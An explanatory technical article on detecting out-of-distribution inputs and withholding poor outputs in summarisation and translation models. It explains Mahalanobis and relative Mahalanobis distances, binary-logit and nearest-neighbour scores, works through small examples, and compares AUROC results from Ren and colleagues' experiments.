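# Out-of-distribution detection from the final-layer embeddings of language models, and its use in selective prediction

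## Language models, their embeddings and unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Researchers studied it first for image classifiers and later for text classifiers. For models that write text, one family of methods uses vectors that the model already computes as it processes a text. If the vector for a new text is far from the vectors of the training texts, the new text is probably unfamiliar, and the system around the model can warn the user or withhold the output.

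In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), Ren, Luo and colleagues describe a failure that such a warning might catch. They fine-tuned (further trained) PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. XSum has 204,045 training articles, according to *What is this Article about?* (2019). They then ran the model on news from other publishers, CNN and the Daily Mail. It often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted", including for a story about a man who fled the police in Kansas City and jumped into a creek in his underwear, and for another about a potato crisp shaped like a skull. Human raters gave both summaries the lowest possible score, 0.2, which is 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, divided by five.

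Ren and colleagues do not explain where the sentence comes from. It was probably a copyright notice scraped from the web along with the training summaries. Two findings about XSum make this plausible without proving it. *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning* (2023) reports that three models trained on XSum all inserted the same false phrase, about an investigation into Russian meddling in the 2016 election, into the summary of a more recent article. The training summaries mention that investigation several times. In *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021) checked 200 XSum examples by hand and found that 55% had a reference summary that was incomplete or contained names or facts missing from the article. Training on such pairs rewards a model for writing things the article does not support. This may even help on BBC news from the period the training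 data covers, because the facts the model remembers are often true there.

### From text to vectors

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) given the tokens before it. A conditional language model does the same given an input text as well, such as an article to summarise or a sentence to translate. If the input is $x$ and the output consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole output is a product of one factor per token:

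$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the output tokens before position $t$.

Ren and colleagues use encoder-decoder Transformers, which have two stacks of layers. The first stack, the encoder, processes the input. It starts with one vector for each input token, and every layer updates each vector using information from the others. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. By the final layer, the hidden state of the word "bank" reflects whether the article is about rivers or loans.

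The decoder then writes the output one token at a time. At each step it passes the tokens written so far through its own layers, which also draw on the encoder's final hidden states. The last layer produces a vector for the current position, which the model converts into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A search procedure then picks a token and appends it to the output. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the input to every later step. Ren and colleagues give this as one reason why unfamiliar inputs are more dangerous in text generation than in classification. Their other reason is that a text generator can produce any string, whereas a classifier can only choose a wrong label from a fixed list.

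The detection methods use the hidden states of the final layer. In the translation model of Ren and colleagues, each hidden state is a vector of 512 numbers. Averaging the encoder's vectors over all input tokens gives one vector for the input text, called the input embedding. Averaging the decoder's vectors gives the output embedding, one vector for the text the model generates.

A decoder-only model, the type behind GPT-3 and most general-purpose models since, has a single stack of layers. The prompt and the answer form one continuous sequence, and each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Because there is no separate encoder, an input embedding has to come from the prompt's positions in the same stack. Of the prompt's tokens, only the last has a hidden state that can reflect the whole prompt. Ren and colleagues expected their method to work on decoder-only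 models but did not test it on any.

### Perplexity

Since the decoder attaches a probability to every token it writes, a measure of confidence comes with the output at no extra cost. Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

If a model gives the two tokens of an output probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the average negative logarithm is $\log 4$, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had drawn each token from four equally likely candidates. If the model gives every token a probability of 1, the perplexity is 1. Dividing by the number of tokens, $T$, keeps long outputs from getting a higher perplexity merely because they are long.

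Perplexity is a sensible OOD score to try first. For classifiers, the standard simple score is the probability of the most likely label, and perplexity is the closest equivalent for a sequence of tokens. Training also minimizes the logarithm of perplexity on the reference outputs, so one might hope that the model's outputs will have low perplexity where it has learned the task and high perplexity elsewhere.

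A language model can be confident and wrong. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a version of this for a wide class of decoder-only Transformers, using the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a model copies some endless string with complete certainty, however long a piece of it is supplied, then there must be other strings that it copies wrongly, even though the logarithm of the perplexity of the correct copy falls towards zero, its best possible value, as these strings get longer. For example, when a long run of zeros ends in a one, that final digit changes the model's probabilities less as the run gets longer, until the model writes a zero at the end, just as it does for a run of only zeros. The logarithm of perplexity is an average over all the tokens, so one wrong token among thousands barely changes it. Veličković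 and colleagues observed the effect in a small Transformer trained only to copy and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google.

The proof computes perplexity on the correct copy, whereas an OOD score would use the text the model wrote. Scoring the model's own text doesn't help, because the model gives its wrong copy nearly the same high probabilities as it gives the correct copy of the all-zero string. The proof requires long sequences, so it doesn't show how perplexity behaves on a one-sentence summary, but it does show that low perplexity doesn't guarantee a correct output.

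### Two definitions of out-of-distribution

The textbook definition is about probability. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, write the set of OOD inputs as

$$\mathbb{O} = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : p_{\mathrm{ID}}(x) < \epsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible texts, $p_{\mathrm{ID}}$ is the distribution of the in-domain data (data from the same source as the training set), and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. A cooking recipe is OOD for a news summariser because a process that generates news articles would almost never generate a recipe.

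Nobody can compute $p_{\mathrm{ID}}$ for real articles, and the definition doesn't specify $\epsilon$. Experiments therefore use the source dataset instead, labelling a text in-domain if it comes from the same dataset as the training data and OOD if it comes from a different one. This rule is easy to apply and usually sensible, but it can mislabel texts of both kinds, because a BBC article may be very unlike other BBC articles and a text from another dataset may closely resemble the training data.

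The second case appears in the translation experiments of Ren and colleagues. They trained an English-French model on WMT15, the data of a yearly translation competition, and tested it on several other collections, including a set of legal texts. The legal texts are OOD by dataset label, yet 48.8% of the distinct words in a sample of them also occur in the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out text from the training source itself. When Ren and colleagues also counted sequences of up to four words, the legal texts had the second-highest overlap with the training data, below the held-out text but above three news and discussion test sets from the WMT competition. Shared vocabulary is a crude proxy for probability, so this does not prove that the legal texts have a high $p_{\mathrm{ID}}$. But it suggests that a detector that accepts them may be correct under the textbook definition,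 even though the dataset definition counts this as an error.

Because unfamiliarity comes in degrees, Ren and colleagues divide their summarisation datasets into near shift (news from other publishers) and far shift (dialogues and informal stories). They support this division by measuring each dataset's word overlap with the XSum training data. They use the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of word sequences that two datasets share divided by the number that occur in either. The table gives the geometric mean of the similarities for sequences of one to four words.

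| Test dataset | Texts | Similarity to XSum training data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BBC news | 7.3% | in-domain |
| CNN/DailyMail | news from two publishers | 6.2% | near |
| Newsroom | news from 38 publications | 5.3% | near |
| Reddit TIFU | informal personal stories | 2.8% | far |
| ForumSum | forum conversations | 2.7% | far |
| SAMSum | casual chat dialogues | 1.2% | far |

The gap between Newsroom and Reddit TIFU is wide enough to justify the dividing line, but CNN/DailyMail, the dataset that triggered the copyright sentence, is only slightly below the BBC's own test articles. The division is less clear for translation because the model handles single sentences, which leave less room for datasets to differ.

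### AUROC and FPR95

A detector assigns each text a score, with higher scores meaning less familiar. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is one of the two measures researchers mostly use to grade detectors. It is the probability that a randomly drawn OOD text gets a higher score than a randomly drawn in-domain text. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance. Below 0.5, the in-domain text gets the higher score more often than the OOD text does.

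The second number, FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positives), is the share of OOD texts that the system accepts as in-domain at the threshold where it accepts 95% of in-domain texts. A lower FPR95 is better.

Suppose a detector gives seven BBC articles scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and three chat dialogues scores of 7, 8 and 10. Pairing each article with each dialogue gives 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. The dialogue has the higher score in 19 of them. The two exceptions pair the article at 9 with the dialogues at 7 and 8. The AUROC is therefore 19/21, or about 0.90, which looks good.

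The threshold for the FPR95 must accept at least 95% of the articles. With only seven articles, that means accepting all of them, so the threshold has to be 9 or just above. The dialogues that scored 7 and 8 are then accepted too, and the FPR95 is two out of three, or 67%. If the odd article had scored 6.5 instead of 9, the AUROC would have been about 0.1 higher, at 1, and the FPR95 would have been zero. A single unusual in-domain text can therefore change the FPR95 much more than the AUROC.

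Real detectors show the same pattern. On the Reddit stories, Hofmann and colleagues tested a score based on the distance from an input to its nearest neighbours among the training texts. It reached an AUROC of 0.945 but an FPR95 of 51%, so about half of the stories would have passed as BBC news. Another distance score had an AUROC four points higher on the same data, at 0.986, and let through 2.4%. FPR95 is more informative for anyone running a filter at a fixed threshold, though AUROC remains useful for comparing scores before a threshold has been chosen.

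Neither number depends on how common OOD texts are, but their frequency matters a great deal in deployment. If 10 of 1,000 incoming texts are OOD, a detector with a perfect FPR95 of zero catches all 10. It also rejects 5% of the other 990, which is about 50 texts, so about five out of six alarms are false.

### Flagging the input or judging the output

The discussion so far has concerned the input, but a user of a summariser cares about whether the summary is good. Ren and colleagues show another article from CNN/DailyMail, the dataset that contains the creek story. It is about a student in Alberta who left his headlights on all day and came back to find a friendly note and a battery charger. The BBC-trained model summarised the article in one accurate sentence, close to the article's opening, and the raters gave the summary 0.8.

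Both articles are OOD by label, so a detector is correct to flag both. But a system that withholds the output for every flagged text would withhold a good summary along with a useless one. Predicting whether the output will be good, and abstaining only when it probably will not be, is a separate task that Ren and colleagues call selective generation. It is harder to evaluate than OOD detection, which can be checked against dataset labels. Summary quality is difficult to measure automatically across datasets whose reference summaries differ in length and style, so Ren and colleagues paid crowd workers to rate 400 summaries.

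## Measuring how far a text lies from the training data

The distance between a text's embedding and the embeddings of the training texts can be used both to flag unfamiliar inputs and to hold back poor outputs. Ren and colleagues measure it with the Mahalanobis distance, a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance, and a small classifier. All three methods work without changing the language model, but they need a sample of in-domain texts. The relative distance and the classifier also need a sample of broad web text for comparison.

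### The Mahalanobis distance

The starting point is the input embedding $z$, the average of the encoder's final-layer vectors (an operation called mean pooling). It is a list of $d$ numbers. Ren and colleagues compute it for 10,000 articles from the XSum training set and fit a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to the resulting vectors. The fit consists of a mean and a covariance matrix. The mean $\mu$ is the average embedding. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is a $d$-by-$d$ table of how much each coordinate varies from article to article and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a new embedding is then

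$$\mathrm{MD}(z; \mu, \Sigma) = (z-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

Statisticians usually take the square root of this quantity. Leaving it out changes no ranking.

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides each coordinate's difference from the mean by its standard deviation, squares the result, and adds up these squares over all coordinates. A difference of 3 contributes 9 if the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 3. The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ also accounts for correlations. If two coordinates almost always rise together, a text in which one rises while the other falls gets a large MD, even if each value is ordinary by itself. Euclidean distance ignores both the standard deviations and the correlations.

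Ren and colleagues fit a second Gaussian, with its own mean and covariance matrix, to the output embeddings they get by running the decoder over the human-written reference summaries. A new article gets an input MD once the encoder has processed it, and an output MD once the model has written a summary. The output MD measures how much that summary differs from the summaries in the training data. It does not directly compare the summary with the article, although the decoder's embeddings carry some information about the article.

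The method comes from image classification. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted a Gaussian to each class of images, with a separate mean for each class and one shared covariance matrix, and scored a new image by its MD to the nearest class. If the features of every class follow a Gaussian with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form computed by a softmax layer (the layer that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities). They therefore reasoned that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be roughly Gaussian. Other distributions could lead to the same softmax layer, so Lee and colleagues also tested the idea. They assigned each image to the class with the smallest MD and got about the same accuracy as the softmax layer.

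Lee and colleagues tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles), using house numbers as the OOD images. The FPR95 was 67.5% for the probability of the most likely class and 45.5% for the plain MD. They reduced the MD's FPR95 to 3.6% by changing each image's pixel values slightly to reduce its distance and by combining the distances from several layers. Ren and colleagues use neither technique for text. The first has no direct equivalent for text because a token, unlike a pixel's brightness, cannot change by a small amount.

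Lee's argument for the Gaussian shape doesn't apply to language models either, because it concerns features that belong to labelled classes and feed into a softmax layer over those classes. News articles have no such labels, so Ren and colleagues fit a single Gaussian to all of them, including sport, politics and crime. The Gaussian is therefore a convenient approximation, and it can be justified only by how well it works in practice.

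### Subtracting what every text has in common

A text can lie far from the training data for uninteresting reasons. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from known bacteria, then tested whether it gave lower probabilities to sequences from unknown bacteria. The probabilities separated the two groups poorly, with an AUROC of 0.626. They depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters in a sequence that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. A sequence from an unknown bacterium could get a higher probability than one from a known bacterium simply because its GC-content was high.

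Their remedy starts from the assumption that a sequence $x$ consists of a background part $x_B$, which follows statistics common to the whole population, and a semantic part $x_S$, with patterns specific to the training data. In a text, the background part would be frequent words such as "the" and "of". If the two parts are independent, then $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. Ren, Liu and colleagues train a second model on corrupted copies of the training sequences, in which they replace letters at random. Replacing 10 to 20% of them usually worked well. The corruption destroys the specific patterns and leaves the general statistics for the second model to learn. If $p_\theta$ is the original model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model, the logarithm of their ratio is

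$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

The terms for $x_B$ cancel, provided that both models fit the background equally well.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to the MD of classifiers in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They kept one Gaussian per class, fitted another to all the training data regardless of class, and subtracted the MD to this background Gaussian from the MD to each class. They called the difference the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) and used the smallest RMD over the classes as the score.

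A simulation in the 2021 paper illustrates the benefit. Two in-domain classes differ only in the first of 1,024 coordinates, where their means are −1 and +1. The standard deviation is 0.25 in every coordinate. The OOD points lie around −3 and +3 in the first coordinate and follow the same distribution as the in-domain points in the other 1,023. An OOD point is typically eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds about 64 to its MD. But the MD sums over all 1,024 coordinates, and for in-domain points it averages about 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45. This noise partly hides the increase of 64, so the AUROC of the MD is only 0.83. The RMD has an AUROC of 1 because the subtraction removes the noise from the 1,023 uninformative coordinates. The class Gaussians and the background Gaussian are nearly identical in those coordinates, so the same noise appears in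 both distances.

Ren, Fort and colleagues found a similar pattern in real image features. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The OOD images were distinguishable from the training images only along the 120 or so directions in which the training features varied most. The remaining directions contributed much of the MD but did not separate the two datasets. Replacing the MD with the RMD raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81.

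The RMD's advantage over the MD mostly disappeared when the model had already been fine-tuned on labelled in-domain data. On CLINC, a dataset of user requests sorted by intent, the AUROC with a pretrained BERT (an encoder-only language model) was 0.755 for the MD and 0.920 for the RMD. After fine-tuning on the intent labels, it was 0.979 for the MD and 0.976 for the RMD. Ren, Fort and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning on labels removes most of the shared variation, so the subtraction has little effect. DNA was an exception, with 0.559 for the MD and 0.720 for the RMD even after fine-tuning. A summariser fine-tuned on article-summary pairs seems closer to the DNA case, since Ren and colleagues found that the RMD beat the MD on every OOD dataset in their summarisation tests.

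### The background for a language model

The 2021 recipe needs class labels, because without them the in-domain Gaussian and the background Gaussian would be the same. Ren and colleagues therefore get the background from other data. The single Gaussian fitted to the XSum articles serves as the in-domain one. For the background they use 10,000 documents from C4, a large collection of English web pages. If $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the background embeddings, the score is

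$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z; \mu, \Sigma) - \mathrm{MD}(z; \mu_0, \Sigma_0)$$

For translation, both samples have 100,000 examples, and the background comes from ParaCrawl, a collection of English-French sentence pairs from the web.

The output score works the same way, except that the in-domain Gaussian uses reference outputs written by people, while the background Gaussian uses outputs that the model generates from the background inputs. Ren and colleagues use generated outputs because web pages don't come with reference summaries, and this avoids having to write them. They also expect the model's outputs on unfamiliar web pages to contain faults that a detector should pick up, such as repetition or irrelevant sentences, and so to contrast more strongly with good reference summaries. For translation only the second reason applies, since ParaCrawl already includes French translations.

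Because of this asymmetry, part of the output RMD may measure the difference between machine-written and human-written text. The model writes every output at test time, including those for ordinary BBC articles, so this would raise the scores of both in-domain and OOD articles. An equal rise would not affect their order, but it is another reason not to give the score's absolute value much weight.

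### A worked example

Suppose embeddings had two coordinates instead of hundreds. The first might represent the number of names in a text, which varies as much among BBC articles as across the web, and the second might represent formality, which varies less among BBC articles. Real coordinates rarely have such clear meanings. The BBC articles have mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in both coordinates. The web pages have mean (0, 3), with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second. Text A lies at (3, 0) and text B at (0, 2.5).

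| Text | MD to BBC articles | MD to web pages | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 0) | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| B = (0, 2.5) | 6.25 | 0.03 | 6.22 |

Text A is less familiar than text B according to MD, but text B is less familiar by a wide margin according to RMD. Text A is unusual only in the first coordinate, where it is three standard deviations from both the BBC mean and the web mean. This adds 9 to both squared distances, which cancels when RMD subtracts one from the other. Text B is closer to the BBC mean, but it deviates from that mean in the same direction as web pages do, and it lies almost at their centre.

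Because of the same cancellation, a text far from both collections can pass as in-domain. If text A moves to (100, 0), its MD to the BBC articles rises to 10,000 and its MD to the web pages to 10,001, so its RMD is still −1. RMD only measures which of the two collections a text fits better. The plain MD would flag this text as out-of-domain.

### RMD as a likelihood ratio

RMD is closely related to the ratio of two Gaussian probabilities. A Gaussian's density $p$ falls as the MD grows:

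$$-2\log p(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z; \mu, \Sigma) + \log|\Sigma| + d\log 2\pi$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of the covariance matrix, a measure of how widely the Gaussian spreads. Writing this for the in-domain density $p_{\mathrm{in}}$ and for the background density $p_0$, subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = 2\log\frac{p_0(z)}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(z)} + \log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

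RMD is therefore twice the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant that depends on the two determinants. Ren and colleagues include these determinants in an unspecified constant. They interpret a negative score as a sign that a text is relatively in-domain and a positive score as a sign that it is OOD, but this interpretation is exact only if the determinants are equal.

In the worked example, the covariance determinants are 1 for the in-domain Gaussian and 9 for the background Gaussian, so the two are equally likely where RMD is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. A third text at (0, 1.5) has an RMD of 2.25 − 0.25 = 2, so a filter with its threshold at zero would reject it, even though its density is about 10% higher under the in-domain Gaussian than under the background Gaussian. With more coordinates, the RMD at which the two are equally likely can be much further from zero. If the background variance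 were 10% higher than the in-domain variance in each of 1,024 uncorrelated coordinates, that RMD would be about 98.

The constant is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect the ranking or the AUROC. It matters only if someone uses zero as the threshold. It is safer to follow the usual practice and set the threshold on held-out in-domain texts, for example at the value that accepts 95% of them, because this requires no assumption about the determinants.

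### The binary-logit score

With one sample of in-domain embeddings and one of background embeddings, it is also possible to skip the Gaussians and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Ren and colleagues use logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates:

$$s(z) = \beta^T z + \beta_0$$

Training adjusts the weights $\beta$ and the offset $\beta_0$ so that $s(z)$, called the logit, is high for background texts and low for in-domain ones. The logit estimates the log odds that a text comes from the background sample. Ren and colleagues use it directly as the OOD score instead of converting it into a probability. Conversion would preserve the order in principle, but it makes large values hard to tell apart. Logits of 20 and 40, for example, both become probabilities that are practically 1. The 2019 DNA paper includes an earlier, similar method in its comparisons,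 a classifier that separates real training sequences from randomly corrupted ones.

The classifier and RMD are relatives. If the two samples are equally large, Bayes' rule turns the log-odds into the log-likelihood ratio, so under the two fitted Gaussians the logit equals half the RMD plus a constant. Now suppose that both Gaussians have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Multiplying out the two distances gives

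$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = 2(\mu_0 - \mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu - \mu_0^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu_0$$

Both distances contain the term $z^T\Sigma^{-1}z$, the only one quadratic in $z$, so it cancels when one distance is subtracted from the other. The difference is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $z$ plus a constant, as in logistic regression. Lee and colleagues use the same algebra to argue that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax layer.

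If both Gaussians in the worked example had variance 1 in each coordinate, the RMD would be $6z_2 - 9$, where $z_2$ is the second coordinate. Text A would score −9 and text B would score 6. The score would not depend on the first coordinate, and it would keep falling as a text moved away from the web pages. A text at (0, −10) is ten standard deviations from the BBC mean, but it would score −69, lower than a typical BBC article, because it lies on the side opposite the web pages. With the original covariances, its RMD is 81, and a detector would flag it.

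RMD estimates a separate covariance matrix for each sample, so its decision boundary can be curved, while that of logistic regression is always flat. However, logistic regression has only $d+1$ parameters to learn, does not assume that the embeddings are Gaussian, and directly optimises the separation between the two samples.

### How much depends on the background data

RMD and the binary-logit score both measure unfamiliarity by comparing the in-domain data with a background, so changing the background changes which texts count as unfamiliar. If the background in the worked example instead has mean (3, 0), with variance 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, text A has an RMD of 9 and text B an RMD of −1. This reverses their earlier ranking, although the texts and the in-domain data are the same.

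Ren and colleagues made the background as general as possible, hoping it would represent every other domain. To test how much the choice matters, they replaced ParaCrawl with sentences from C4 documents for the translation model. The AUROC of the input RMD changed by at most 0.05 on eight of nine test sets. On the legal texts, where it was already below chance, it fell from 0.389 to 0.269. They concluded that the method is robust to the choice of background. This is good evidence that one broad web crawl can replace another, but they didn't test a narrow or specialised background.

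Hofmann and colleagues are more cautious and list the choice of such auxiliary data as a limitation of their own method. The data shape the boundary between in-domain and OOD, which may be in the wrong place if the unfamiliar texts in deployment look different. They also point out that a large, diverse collection isn't always available, such as when translating from a less widely spoken language. MD has the advantage here because it needs only in-domain data.

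### Requirements and costs

All these scores require access to the model's hidden states, which are available to someone who runs an open model but not to a customer of a service that returns only text. The scores add little computation at run time. The model already computes the vectors in the forward pass that produces the output, and an MD then takes roughly $d^2$ multiplications, about a million for the 1,024 coordinates of the large PEGASUS model. RMD takes twice as many, and logistic regression takes about a thousand. The input scores are ready before the decoder generates any text, so a system that rejects the input can skip generation.

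Most of the computation happens beforehand. The model has to process thousands of in-domain and background texts and, for the output RMD, generate an output for every background text. Each Gaussian then needs an invertible $d$-by-$d$ covariance matrix, which takes at least $d+1$ texts. This is because a covariance matrix estimated from $n$ texts around their own mean has variation in at most $n-1$ directions, and inverting it means dividing by the variance in every direction, which fails if any variance is zero. For this reason, when Hofmann and colleagues varied the number of background texts for PEGASUS, they evaluated RMD only from 1,024 texts upwards, although the strict minimum is 1,025. An estimate from barely enough texts is still unreliable, because some variances come out much too small by chance, and deviations in those directions then count far too much. Ren and colleagues used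 about ten texts per coordinate for summarisation and almost two hundred for translation.

A common workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions in which the training embeddings vary. *Igeood* (2022), a paper on OOD detection for classifiers, notes that the covariance matrix in the method of Lee and colleagues often can't be inverted, and that the pseudo-inverse is then used instead. The resulting score ignores the remaining directions. A text that deviates only in a direction in which no training text varies therefore gets an MD of zero, although such a deviation should be the clearest sign that the text is unfamiliar.

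The Gaussian assumption can also fail in ways that more data won't fix. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied 44 image models and traced the uneven performance of MD to large differences in feature vector length, which a Gaussian with a shared covariance does not describe well. Dividing every vector by its own length before fitting the Gaussians consistently improved MD-based detection. This would be easy to try on language model embeddings, though their evidence comes from images.

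### Nearest neighbours

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) presents a method that does not need a Gaussian. The method, originally for images, scales the training embeddings and the new embedding to length one. The score is the Euclidean distance from the new embedding to the $k$-th nearest training embedding, and the input counts as OOD if the score exceeds a threshold. With $k = 1$, a single odd training text would give every similar text a low score. A larger $k$ reduces this risk because a low score then requires several similar training texts. Ren and colleagues use $k = 1000$ when they apply the method to language models.

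The advantage is clearest when the training data form separate clusters. Suppose that half the training embeddings, say those of sport articles, lie around (10, 0) and the other half, say politics, lie around (0, 10). The mean is (5, 5), so a new text at (5, 5) has an MD of zero, the lowest possible value, although no training text is near it. After all embeddings are scaled to length one, the clusters lie around (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new text lies at about (0.71, 0.71), about 0.77 from the centre of either cluster. If the original clusters had a standard deviation of around 1, this is several times the typical distance between neighbours within a cluster. Lee and colleagues could avoid the problem by fitting one Gaussian per class, but fitting a single Gaussian to all news articles does not avoid it.

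One weakness of the nearest-neighbour method is that Euclidean distance weights every coordinate equally, however much that coordinate normally varies. The method also has no background term to cancel shared variation. It has to store the training embeddings, which for all 204,045 XSum articles means about 209 million numbers, compared with about a million for a covariance matrix, and a direct search compares each new text with every article. It also requires a choice of $k$. Ren and colleagues used the value recommended for images and acknowledge that it may not be the best one for text, but tuning it would require a separate validation set, which MD, RMD and the binary-logit score don't need.

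## How well the scores detect unfamiliar texts in summarisation and translation

In 2022, Ren and colleagues tested their scores on a summarisation model and a translation model. Each model was trained for one task on one known dataset, so it is clear which texts count as in-domain. Two other groups have since tested some of the same scores, and their results only partly agree with the original ones.

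The summariser is PEGASUS-large, fine-tuned on XSum. Its OOD test sets are the two news collections and the three collections of dialogues and stories described earlier. The translator is a base-size Transformer that Ren and colleagues trained for 2 million steps on the English-French data of WMT15. It reached 39.9 BLEU on newstest2014, a set of news sentences. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

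For translation, the in-domain test texts are sentences held out from the training source, and nine other collections serve as OOD data. Newstest2014 and two sets of online discussions about news come from the WMT competition. Five more come from OPUS, an archive of translated texts, and cover law, medicine, the Koran, information technology (IT) and subtitles. The ninth, MTNT, consists of noisy comments from Reddit.

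### Summarisation

The table gives the AUROC of each score for telling a test set from BBC news.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Energy | 0.460 | 0.592 | 0.960 | 0.899 | 0.981 |
| Dropout ensemble (10 outputs) | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Nearest neighbours, input | 0.887 | 0.743 | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.955 |
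| Nearest neighbours, output | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.926 | 0.968 |
| MD, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| MD, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| RMD, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| RMD, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Binary logits, input | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Binary logits, output | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

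Chats and forum stories are easy to distinguish from BBC news. On the three far-shift datasets, MD, RMD and the binary-logit score all reach at least 0.97, whether they use input or output embeddings, and even perplexity reaches at least 0.80. The methods differ most on CNN/DailyMail, where the summariser produced its copyright notices.

Perplexity does worse than chance there, with an AUROC of 0.424. The model was usually more confident in its summary of a CNN or Daily Mail article than in that of a BBC article. Ren and colleagues do not explain this, but the reference summaries in XSum may be the reason. Tejaswin, Naik and Liu found that many of them are incomplete or go beyond the article. A model trained on such summaries can't predict the next word with much confidence even for a BBC article, so its in-domain perplexity is already high.

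Ren and colleagues also tried two other ways of using the model's predictions. The energy score is based on the logits, the raw numbers that the softmax layer turns into probabilities. If $f_v$ is the logit of token $v$ at one position of the output and $V$ is the vocabulary, the energy at that position is

$$E = -\log\sum_{v \in V} e^{f_v}$$

and the OOD score is the average of $E$ over all positions. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits, but it lowers the energy by 5. The energy therefore retains information about the overall size of the logits that perplexity discards. This helped with far shifts, raising the AUROC on SAMSum from 0.851 to 0.981. On CNN/DailyMail it made little difference, and on Newsroom the energy did worse than perplexity.

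The other attempt uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at every step. If dropout stays on after training, the model gives a slightly different output each time it summarises the same article, as several different models would. Ren and colleagues generated ten outputs per article and averaged their perplexities. The AUROC improved on every dataset but only reached 0.497 on CNN/DailyMail, which is no better than chance. Using ten outputs instead of five never raised the AUROC by more than 0.012.

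The dropout ensemble is also slow. Hofmann and colleagues timed PEGASUS on a batch of 32 texts with fixed-length outputs. The encoder took 28 milliseconds, computing the MD took half a millisecond, and generating the summaries took about 35 seconds. Ten rounds of generation at that speed would take almost six minutes.

The embedding scores are much better at detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles, though not equally. With input embeddings, subtracting the distance to ordinary web pages raises the AUROC from 0.651 for MD to 0.828 for RMD. With output embeddings, MD already reaches 0.944 and RMD adds only 0.014. Ren and colleagues conclude that the nearest-neighbour score is weaker than MD and RMD. This holds in every column of the table except CNN/DailyMail, where the nearest-neighbour score beats both when all three use input embeddings.

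The binary-logit score stands out with an AUROC of 0.997, which is surprisingly high for telling one kind of English-language news from another. The background data may be part of the reason. A broad web crawl such as C4 probably includes many articles from other news publishers. If so, the classifier was trained to reject texts much like the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The score could be lower for a kind of text that the background lacks, but Ren and colleagues did not test a background without news.

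The background data seem to matter less for far shifts. Hofmann and colleagues varied the number of background texts and found that a binary-logit classifier detected Reddit TIFU and SAMSum almost perfectly with only eight. Eight web pages are apparently enough to learn a boundary that separates BBC news from dialogues and personal stories, though they can hardly represent all the ways in which a text can differ from BBC news.

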